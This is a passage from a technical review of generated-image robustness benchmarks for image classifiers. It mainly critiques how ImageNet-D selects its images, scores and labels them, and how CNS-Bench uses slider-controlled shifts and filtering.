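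Careful checking is still necessary because newer editors often fail too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous counterfactual images were difficult to generate. Its edits included giving an animal an exact number of legs. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a samosa changing from triangular to round over a series of pictures, and notes that keeping the class the same without adding artifacts remains difficult.

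Some benchmarks automate part of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that should change, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This check would have caught many objects altered by LANCE's background edits. *SafetyPairs* (2025) instead has a second model answer questions about details that should have stayed the same. In one case, the program rejected an edit because it had needlessly changed a flag.

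The choice of editor can also affect the score. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measured how often a model's decision changed after an edit related to the model's stated reasons. One model's decision changed 82.1% of the time with Qwen-Image-Edit and 74.9% with FLUX.1 Kontext, a weaker editor. This seven-point difference is larger than most of the losses LANCE reported, but the broad trends across models were the same with both editors.

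## ImageNet-D: generated images chosen because models fail on them

Unlike LANCE and ObjectCompose, which start from real photographs, Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D entirely from pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from text prompts. They kept only the pictures that four existing models all misclassified, then had people check that each one showed the named object. Networks trained on ImageNet classify about one in ten of the remaining 4,835 pictures correctly. Low scores are expected because the pictures were selected for being misclassified, much as ImageNet-A's photographs were selected using a single ResNet-50. It is harder to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the unusual backgrounds and materials, and how much from the selection or the generator.

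Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already used the name "ImageNet-D" for an unrelated set with six domains, including paintings, clip art and sketches. Their best network's 29.2% error rate on the "Real" domain is not comparable with any score below.

### From prompts to a pool of pictures

Zhang and colleagues used the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, such as backpacks, benches, plungers and ladles. They took backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a collection of labelled images, and combined each one with every class.

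| Nuisance | Number | Example prompt | Combinations with 113 classes | Pictures in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 3,616 | 573 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images, and each image's label is the class named in its prompt. Each prompt also names one nuisance, but this gives much less control than the game engine used for PUG: ImageNet. The prompt "a knitted backpack" doesn't specify the backpack's shape, the camera angle or the room, so a classifier may fail on the image for a reason unrelated to the knitting.

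Across the whole pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the background pictures, 94.02% of the texture pictures and 93.75% of the material pictures, compared with only 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. Stable Diffusion probably tends to draw a typical example of the object in plain view, which photographs often don't show. Malik and colleagues' suggestion about ObjectCompose may also apply here, since a generator guided by a CLIP-type text network may draw objects in ways that CLIP recognizes easily.

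These figures also imply that the 468 backgrounds lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy by at most 4.2 points on average, even if the model never made a mistake on generated objects in plain surroundings.

### Keeping the shared failures

To get a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that every surrogate model misclassified. With four surrogates $f_1$ to $f_4$, a picture $x$ with label $y$ stays in if

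$$f_k(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, 4$$

A shared failure is a picture that every surrogate model misclassifies. The surrogates were CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher 336-pixel resolution, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All four score 0% on the selected pictures because the pictures were chosen for being shared failures.

A test set is of little use if it is hard only for the models used to select it, so Zhang and colleagues selected images with one to eight surrogate models and measured the accuracy of three others: CLIP ViT-B/16 and the multimodal models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures in text. Accuracy fell as the number of surrogates rose, but more slowly beyond four, and they settled on four.

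Such a fall would not happen if models made mistakes independently. If five models each misclassified a random 5% of the pool, the fifth would still correctly classify 95% of the pictures chosen because the other four failed on them. So the models must tend to fail on the same pictures. Some of those pictures may be hard for any classifier, others may expose a weakness that the models share because of similar training, and some are mislabeled.

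Only a small share of the generated pictures made it into ImageNet-D. In a later training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. If these came from the same pool, ImageNet-D contains at most about 4% of it. Material pictures were kept more often than background pictures, at one for every 6 combinations compared with one for every 14. Backgrounds still make up 78% of the set because there were so many more of them to begin with, so the overall score mostly reflects them.

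### Why people had to check the labels

Selecting for failures also selects for wrong labels. If the prompt asks for a ladle and Stable Diffusion draws a bowl, all four surrogates may correctly answer "bowl", and the picture counts as a shared failure. Let $w$ be the share of the pool with wrong labels and $f$ the share of the correctly labelled pictures that all the surrogates get wrong. If the surrogates never happen to agree with a wrong label, the mislabelled share of the selected pictures is

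$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)f}$$

If 2% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 pictures are wrong and 3% of the correctly labelled pictures are true shared failures, the selection keeps all 200 mislabelled pictures and 294 of the other 9,800. About 40% of the selected pictures are then mislabelled. Better surrogates raise this share because they have fewer true failures in common. If the rate of true shared failures falls to 1%, the selection keeps only 98 correctly labelled pictures, and about two-thirds of the selected set is mislabelled.

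A CLIP model could not have checked these pictures, since they were chosen because CLIP models didn't recognise the object in them. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found that a CLIP-based filter discards many valid pictures along with the out-of-class ones, even among generated pictures not selected for difficulty.

Graduate students made the first check of ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues then used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assess the quality of the labels, in tasks of up to 20 pictures. Zhang and colleagues told the workers which object each picture was meant to show and asked two yes-or-no questions:

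1. Can you recognise this object in the picture, allowing for a rare background, texture, material or style?
2. Could the object in the picture be used as this object?

Each task included hidden tests: one picture that certainly showed the object, one that certainly did not, and some that appeared twice to check that the worker answered consistently. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these tests. They collected answers from ten workers per picture, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement.

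The 91% agreement was measured on only a sample of ImageNet-D. At 20 pictures per task and ten answers per picture, 1,540 tasks cover about 3,080 pictures, and fewer once the hidden tests are subtracted. Agreement of 91% also does not necessarily mean that 91% of the labels are right. But even if about one picture in ten were mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, so mislabelling at that rate cannot explain scores of 10% or 20%.

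The questions were lenient, however. Confirming that a picture shows a plunger is easier than naming the plunger unprompted. The second question could also admit a picture that fits another class better. If Stable Diffusion draws an ordinary mug for "measuring cup", a worker may reasonably say that one could measure with it, and a classifier that answers "mug" will be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues wanted each picture to show a single class, but neither question covered objects from other classes, so the students presumably checked for those.

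### Scores on the final set

The table gives top-1 accuracy (%). The first five networks learned from ImageNet, and the CLIP models classify zero-shot.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.2 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
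| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 | 21.9 |

With 4,835 images, the margin of error on the overall scores is about one point. It is around three or four points for the texture and material scores, so most of the small differences in those columns could be due to chance.

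Zhang and colleagues report that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also score higher on ImageNet-D. For the 17 ImageNet-trained networks in their full results, the two scores have a correlation of 0.65, though the ImageNet-D scores vary little, all falling between 7% and 15%.

CLIP ViT-B/16 leads CLIP ResNet-101 by 12 points on ObjectNet and by 5 on ImageNet. On ImageNet-D, all three CLIP models score within 0.4 points of each other, so the set is little help in choosing between them.

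Some mistakes clearly match the background. CLIP ViT-L/14 labels a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures in the set. The matches often shared the picture's background, or showed an object associated with that background, instead of the object in the picture. These examples illustrate how CLIP fails, but it correctly labeled nearly 96% of the background pictures in the larger pool of generated images from which the set was chosen.

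### Robustness training does not help

The next table compares ResNet-50s with different training. Stylised training, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment all lower the mCE on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) | ImageNet-D accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylised | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
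| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

None of the four improves on ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent real robustness in their setting. The ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy is about ten points below its usual 76%, probably because the comparison covers only the 113 classes.

This claim is stronger than the results support. The largest difference, 1.47 points, is only 71 pictures, and each row describes one trained network. A ResNet-50 was also one of the surrogates, so the set contains only pictures that a network of this design had already failed on. The ordinary network in the table scores 10.22% instead of zero, presumably because its weights differ from the surrogate's. Because all the networks compared are so close to the surrogate, a method could make a ResNet-50 better on typical pictures of backpacks in wheat fields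 without changing this score much. The result does agree with ImageNet-E, whose photographs were not chosen because models failed on them. Stylised training also hurt there, and AugMix and ANT made little difference.

Moving from a plain vision transformer to Swin or ConvNeXt raised accuracy on backgrounds but slightly lowered it on textures and materials. Pretraining ConvNeXt on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset raised accuracy on all three, most on backgrounds.

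### Photographs selected in the same way

The clearest evidence about the selection comes from a control in which Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary ImageNet photographs that all the surrogate models misclassified and tested other models on them. The figures are accuracy (%), and the two multimodal models were given an easier form of the test, described below.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
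|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

Selection alone lowers CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, without any new background, texture or material. This drop is larger than the 46-point gap between its scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-D, which the paper presents as a measure of how challenging the generated pictures are. Zhang and colleagues take the control as evidence that generated pictures expose the failures of untested models about as well as photographs do. That is a fair reading, but the control also shows that a model can score 20% without a distribution shift.

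The 11.09% is probably too low, because some ImageNet labels are wrong and the selection will have raised their share. Ramos and colleagues found 778 validation photographs that are identical to a training photograph but labelled differently, so at least one label in each pair is wrong or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe human checks for the generated pictures but not for the selected photographs. With correct labels, the selected photographs might be no harder than ImageNet-D. But wrong labels would have to affect about 72% of them to explain even half of the 57-point fall.

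For the same reason, the fact that models score lower on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet is weak evidence that ImageNet-D's kind of picture is harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that ObjectNet changes several attributes at once and models still score higher on it, but ObjectNet's builders did not remove the photographs that models recognised.

### How the choice of surrogates affects the ranking

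Phang, Chen and colleagues had studied this kind of selection in language tests three years earlier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), they filtered four existing tests of language understanding with each of 18 models in turn. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and repeatedly removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

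Stronger filtering models produced tests that were harder for all models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Chance is about 33%. The scores were then so close that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the order of the models depended on which one did the filtering. Models that shared a pretrained network with the filter usually dropped several places, and none rose.

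ImageNet-D scores are compressed into a similarly narrow range, and three of the four surrogates are CLIP models. The selection should therefore have lowered the scores of CLIP models most, but CLIP ViT-B/16 still scores almost twice as high as the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. CLIP's true advantage on pictures like these is probably larger than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues published no scores for ImageNet-trained networks on the unselected pool, which would have shown whether it is. The selection might also explain why CLIP ViT-B/32 scores ten points higher than CLIP ViT-B/16 on textures. ViT-B/32 divides a picture into coarser patches than the two ViT-L/14 surrogates do, so it may share fewer of their mistakes about fine patterns.

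Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more questions on which the original human annotators had disagreed. They could not tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might reduce the bias against any one of them, but they do not expect it to resolve disputed labels. ImageNet-D uses a group of four surrogate models, but they are not very varied.

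### Training on easy generated pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on generated pictures would help. They trained two copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 for ten more epochs. One was trained on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra samples of ImageNet photographs, and the other on ImageNet plus the same number of generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. Both sets of extra pictures had the same number per class.

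| ResNet-18 | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| With extra ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| With easy generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

After training on pictures that were all easy for the surrogates, the small ResNet-18 scores nearly six points higher than CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-D. Part of its earlier difficulty must therefore have been unfamiliarity with something that the easy and hard pictures share.

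Unfortunately, the hard and easy pictures share several features. Both show objects in unlikely places and materials, and both were generated by Stable Diffusion, so they share its way of rendering a plunger and whatever artifacts it leaves. There are 111,098 easy pictures but only 61,811 possible prompts, so some of the hard pictures probably have an easy counterpart from the same prompt, which may be a close match.

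ObjectNet helps partly to separate these explanations, because its photographs also show household objects in odd surroundings but involve no generator. Compared with training on the extra ImageNet photographs, training on the generated pictures raised accuracy by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D and by 1.3 on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the ObjectNet gain as a sign of better generalisation. That gain is small, and much smaller than the one on ImageNet-D, which suggests that the network mostly learned about Stable Diffusion's pictures, or about these particular backgrounds and materials, and much less about recognising objects in unusual conditions. Training on pictures made by a different generator from the same prompts would have been a useful comparison.

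### Multimodal models and the two-answer test

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 answer in free text, which may not match any class name. To score them, Zhang and colleagues asked each model whether the main object in the picture was the correct class or the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest probability. For the bench in the swimming pool, the choice would be between a bench and swimming trunks.

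Random guessing gets half of these two-answer questions right, compared with less than 1% when a classifier must choose among 113 classes. The table gives accuracy (%) on these questions and on ImageNet questions in the same format.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 52.9 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 49.65 |
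| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.8 | 75.9 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.8 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 54.1 | 64.76 |

LLaVA's 49.65% is at chance for a choice between two options. It is not a better result than CLIP ViT-B/16's 21.9%, which came from the much harder task of choosing among all the classes. Nobody has reported CLIP ViT-B/16's score with two options, but it could not be lower than 21.9%, because whenever the correct class outscores all the others, it also outscores the one alternative. CLIP ViT-L/14 would score 0% with two options, because on every image it ranks the alternative, its highest-scoring wrong class, above the correct one.

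If a model knows the answer for a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

By this formula, MiniGPT-4 can answer 44% of ImageNet-D questions and 78% of ImageNet questions correctly without guessing. That is a drop of 34 points, twice the 16.8-point drop in the raw scores.

The formula doesn't work for LLaVA, which does worse than guessing on textures and materials. Its score of 36.3% on 573 pictures is too low to plausibly be bad luck. The LLaVA models process pictures with CLIP ViT-L/14, either the ordinary version or the one for 336 pixels. Both versions were surrogates, and the ordinary one also supplied the wrong option, so the test repeatedly offers LLaVA the mistake that its own image network tends to make. MiniGPT-4 uses a different image network, and its scores hardly vary between the three kinds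 of picture. Phang and colleagues saw the same effect on ANLI, a language test whose questions people had written to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the model the question writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance.

LLaVA is therefore not an independent check on whether the surrogates' failures carry over to untested models, and MiniGPT-4 is a better one. The order of the options may also matter, because the published template puts the correct class first. If Zhang and colleagues never varied that order, a bias toward the first or second option would have shifted every score in the table.

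The paper reports that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D despite doing better on other benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that ImageNet-D tests something distinctive. The 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT does score lower, but the 13B version, which appears only in the supplement, scores about a point higher than LLaVA-1.5.

### A newer model

Few ImageNet-D results exist for models released after the paper. The robustness averages for PE-core, SigLIP 2 and IronViT exclude it. In a February 2025 tutorial from the software company Voxel51, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota tested AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next patches of an image and then the words of its caption. AIMv2 scored 41.92% zero-shot, against 25.07% for CLIP ViT-B/32.

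AIMv2's score is the highest reported for a model choosing among all 113 classes, but the comparison with CLIP favours AIMv2. Sahota used a large version of AIMv2 and a small version of CLIP. The images had also been chosen because CLIP models failed on them, whereas AIMv2 was not among the surrogates. The text templates differed slightly, with "Picture of a" for AIMv2 and "A photo of a" for CLIP.

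CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 3.5 points higher in the tutorial than in the original paper on the same 4,835 images. Because the images are identical, sampling error cannot explain the difference. It must come from the set-up, perhaps from the exact wording of the class names. The difference is larger than that between any two CLIP models in the paper.

Newer models may also have trained on generated images. Stable Diffusion's output has spread across the web since 2022, and datasets collected since then are likely to contain some of it. The ResNet-18 experiment suggests that training on even easy generated images could considerably raise a model's ImageNet-D score. This would be domain contamination, which web sketches also cause for ImageNet-Sketch.

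## CNS-Bench: generated shifts of increasing strength

The plates and backpacks that Stable Diffusion draws can differ from the ones in ImageNet. A classifier may therefore fail on a picture like those in ImageNet-D because the object itself looks unfamiliar, rather than because of a background such as a wheat field. In 2023 a group at MIT released Dataset Interfaces, a tool that makes the generator draw each object roughly as it appears in ImageNet. CNS-Bench, short for Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark, uses the same technique and adds control over the strength of the shift, so the same generated fox can stand in a dusting of snow or in a blizzard. Neither project used model failures to select its pictures.

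### A new word for each class

When a diffusion model processes a prompt, its text network first looks up a vector for each word. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, found that one extra vector can capture an object that is hard to describe in words, such as a particular mug. Their method, called textual inversion, takes three to five pictures of the object and searches for the vector $v$ of a made-up word $S_*$:

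$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t, t, c(v)) \bigr\rVert^2$$

This is the same noise-prediction error as in the model's original training, except that the prompt $c(v)$ contains the new word, as in "A photo of $S_*$". The search starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat", and adjusts it step by step to improve the predictions. The model's weights stay fixed, so the new word can appear in sentences with ordinary words, as in "an oil painting of $S_*$".

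In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used textual inversion to learn a new word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from its training photographs. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion almost always draws them empty. This mismatch, more than the grass, seems to explain why a ResNet-50 scored only 2% on pictures from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". With the learned word, accuracy was 90% on ordinary generated plates and 75% on plates in the grass, but it fell to 6% when the prompt asked for empty plates. Tests on a few real photographs of full and empty plates, on a table and on grass, also pointed to the missing food as the cause. The prompts for ImageNet-D used plain class names, so similar mismatches may account for some of its difficulty.

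### Which shifts better models handle better

Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures for 23 shifts, including backgrounds, weather, lighting, colours and art styles. They then filtered the pictures by using CLIP to compare each one with two captions, one naming the class and one naming the shift. They set the cut-off for the class so that 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs would pass. Of the generated pictures without a shift, 92.6% passed, so by CLIP's measure they were more typical of their class than real photographs. Pass rates for the shifted pictures ranged from 89.9% for bright sunlight to 29.9% for a person next to the object, with rain at 48.3%.

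Mechanical Turk workers checked samples for five of the shifts. They found the requested shift and the object more often in the generated pictures than in Bing search results. Pictures retrieved from LAION showed the shift about as often as the generated ones, but showed the object less often.

The group described each shift by two numbers. Its impact is the average fall in accuracy from plain generated pictures to shifted ones. Its slope is that of the line obtained by plotting many models' accuracy on shifted pictures against their accuracy on plain ones, as Taori and colleagues did for photographs. With a slope of 0.5, a model that is ten points better on plain pictures is five points better on shifted ones. "In the water" and "studio lighting" had similar impacts, but studio lighting had the lower slope. In general, lighting shifts had lower slopes than background shifts, and colour shifts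 fell in between. Higher ImageNet accuracy therefore helps more with unusual backgrounds than with unusual lighting, at least on generated pictures that pass a CLIP filter.

### Adapters that work as sliders

Dünkel and colleagues wanted to generate the same picture with a shift, such as snow, at several strengths. This is hard to do through the prompt alone, because a prompt either mentions snow or doesn't, and rewording it can change the whole picture. They first tried adding part of the difference between the text vectors for a prompt with the shift and a prompt without it. This worked for some classes, but for others it produced unrealistic pictures or a shift that did not grow steadily.

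They turned to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to a network's weights. If a layer has a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the adapter has only 8,000 weights. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and keeps $W_0$ fixed.

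Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, showed how to train such an adapter to control one property. For a slider that makes people older, the texts might be "person" ($c$), "old person" ($c_+$) and "young person" ($c_-$). The adapted model, given only the first text, learns to predict

$$\hat{\varepsilon}(c) + \eta\,\bigl[\hat{\varepsilon}(c_+) - \hat{\varepsilon}(c_-)\bigr]$$

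where all three predictions come from the original model and $\eta$ is a fixed weight. If the predictions for one value are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.38, and $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.48.

For CNS-Bench the two contrasting texts are the class alone and the class "in heavy snow", or whichever shift the adapter is for. (The formula printed in the paper adds the two predictions without subtracting, although Dünkel and colleagues describe the adapter as capturing the direction between the texts.) The class itself enters through its learned word. Across the whole model, the result is

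$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The strength $s$ can take any value when the picture is generated, without further training. For example, a weight of 0.30 with an adapter value of 0.04 becomes 0.32 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.40 at $s = 2.5$.

The first denoising steps mostly determine where things are, and the later ones fill in their appearance. Dünkel and colleagues therefore leave the adapter off for the first 25 of 100 steps, a technique Gandikota and colleagues had also used. All images in a series start from the same noise and are identical up to that point, so the fox roughly keeps its pose as the snow gets deeper. Running the adapter from the start could produce a different fox.

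CNS-Bench has 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The benchmark uses a separate adapter for each combination of its 100 classes and 14 shifts. Training all 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, compared with 350 for generating the images. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes sliders that need no training, which might make it practical to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

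### The strength at which a classifier first fails

With a series of pictures, the group can record where a classifier $f$ first goes wrong. The failure point of a series for class $c$ is

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\, s : f(X(s)) \neq c \,\}$$

where $X(s)$ is the picture at strength $s$. The published set uses six strengths, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. If a classifier is right at 0, 0.5 and 1.0, wrong at 1.5 and right again at 2.0, its failure point is 1.5, and the true threshold lies somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5.

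Failures are spread over a wider range of strengths for some shifts than for others. With snow, classifiers fail on a few more pictures at each strength, while with the cartoon style, many failures come at once, at a strength of around 1.5. For paintings, the pattern also depends on the network. Failures rise sharply at 1.5 for the convolutional ConvNeXt but build up gradually for DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe. Someone fitting a camera to a vehicle might prefer the gradual pattern even if the two averages were equal, because failures in moderate conditions would give some warning of worse ones.

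The slider's strength values only roughly track how strongly a shift appears in an image. When the group compared neighbouring strengths, the stronger image matched the shift better by CLIP's measure in only 73% of cases. A strength of 1.5 also doesn't represent the same degree of change for fog as for plush toys. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* measures the severity of ordinary corruptions by how much the image changes for a human viewer. CNS-Bench has no such common scale, so failure points are best compared between classifiers on the same shift.

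### Removing pictures that have lost their object

A slider that adds snow can also destroy the object when set to a high strength. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated about 18,000 pictures in the snow and cartoon styles, all from series whose unshifted picture clearly showed the class. They accepted the pictures that strong classifiers recognised easily. Two graduate students labelled each of the other 2,700 pictures as showing the class, partly showing it or not showing it. For a sample from the benchmark, people also said whether they could clearly see the shift.

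| Strength $s$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly shows the class (%), snow and cartoon, before filtering | 99.6 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 84.2 | 71.1 |
| Shift clearly visible (%) | – | 24 | 49 | 76 | 84 |

At the strengths where people can usually see the shift, many pictures no longer clearly show the object, so the benchmark needs a filter.

It has four tests and discards a picture that fails at least two:

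1. The picture's CLIP similarity to "A picture of a" plus the class name.
2. Its CLIP similarity to the same text with the shift added.
3. The similarity of its CLIP image vector to that of the unshifted picture.
4. The same comparison with vectors from DINOv2.

The filter uses no networks trained on ImageNet labels, so that it does not favour the ImageNet classifiers under test. On the labelled images, it removed 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the valid ones. A filter using only CLIP's text similarity removed 90% of the out-of-class images and 36% of the valid ones.

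Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are out-of-class. The combined filter keeps 804 pictures, of which 12 (1.5%) are out-of-class. The CLIP-only filter keeps 586, of which 10 (1.7%) are out-of-class, but it removes three times as many valid pictures.

This loss can bias the measured accuracy, because a fox half hidden by snow is hard both for CLIP to match with "fox" and for a classifier to recognise. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 valid pictures right, a filter that discards 360 at random leaves its accuracy at 80%. If the filter instead discards 240 of the 800 that the classifier gets right and 120 of the 200 it gets wrong, the same classifier scores 87.5% (560 of 640). Dünkel and colleagues found this effect for ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell less on CLIP-filtered pictures than on those approved by people as the shift grew stronger. On the combined filter's pictures, it fell at nearly the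 same rate as on the approved ones.

People later checked a random 300 images from the finished benchmark and found 3 out of class. That is 1%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be nearly 3%. This is a good result for a set that, unlike ImageNet-D, had almost no human checking of individual pictures. But the group labelled only snow and cartoon images when designing the filter, so the filter's error rates on tattoos or sandstorms could differ.

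Classifiers are scored only on series that pass the filter at every strength, which leaves 192,168 of the original 420,000 pictures, or 32,028 per strength. This makes the comparison between strengths fair, since each uses the same series. But it also removes the mild pictures of any series that fails at a higher strength, so the remaining objects are those that Stable Diffusion can still draw recognisably under heavy snow.

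A second side effect involves CLIP and DINOv2, which help choose the pictures and are also among the classifiers tested. The two-of-four rule reduces CLIP's power to exclude a picture, but three of the four tests still use CLIP. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement's datasheet that pretrained filters can introduce bias. Comparing CLIP's scores on the human-approved pictures with its scores on the filtered set could show how large that bias is.

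### How close the pictures are to photographs

To measure the effect of the learned words, the group generated 200 pictures for each of 100 random classes. Using the learned word instead of the plain class name lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%, which is still a little below its usual accuracy on photographs.

The finished benchmark is easier than ImageNet, even for the same models. ResNet-50 classifies 91% of its unshifted images correctly and ConvNeXt-B 93%, compared with 80.2% and 83.8% on ImageNet. The choice of classes and the filter probably both contribute. Images with snow at $s = 1$ may therefore still be easier to classify than plain ImageNet photographs, so only the change in accuracy as $s$ increases along a series is informative.

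*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) groups photographs of ten kinds of object by what is unusual about them: pose, shape, texture, context or weather. For a comparison with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset's training photographs, then tested it on the weather photographs and on new slider pictures of the same ten kinds of object.

Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, and fog lowered it the most. Accuracy remained higher than on real photographs, where it was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog. The fog figure comes from only 24 photographs, so its margin of error is about 19 points.

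Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the OOD-CV photographs, such as cropped objects and poor image quality. Consistent with this, the classifier scored 66.7% on the 129 of 500 photographs in which CLIP could not clearly identify the weather, about the same as on clear cases of snow or rain. But the gap could also arise because the generated weather is too mild or the generated objects are too easy to classify. Accuracy on OOD-CV photographs taken in good weather would help decide between these explanations by showing how much accuracy the classifier loses on real photographs even without bad weather.

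A generated test could have the wrong level of difficulty and still rank models correctly. Checking this requires scores for many models on both generated and real images, and the published weather comparison covers only one model. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between results on ImageNet-C's type of corruption and results on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad weather and darkness. Simple corruptions may therefore be harder to improve on than their unrealistic look suggests. In medical imaging, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared classical perturbations with generated versions of chest X-rays and mammograms in which the scanner type or the patient's recorded sex was changed. The generated images better predicted performance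 on real shifted data, including the order of the models. Nobody has published the same comparison for CNS-Bench's snow and fog.

The evidence for the styles is better. The group fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet photographs and CNS-Bench pictures, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6% and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated cartoons and tattoos, styles the group chose with ImageNet-R in mind, must resemble real ones closely enough for the network to learn something useful from them.

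### Rankings that depend on strength

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change as a shift gets stronger. In the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) loses less accuracy than competing models at low strength but more at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking stays the same at every strength. They found similar changes on ImageNet-C with seven levels of reduced contrast, so the effect is not specific to generated images.

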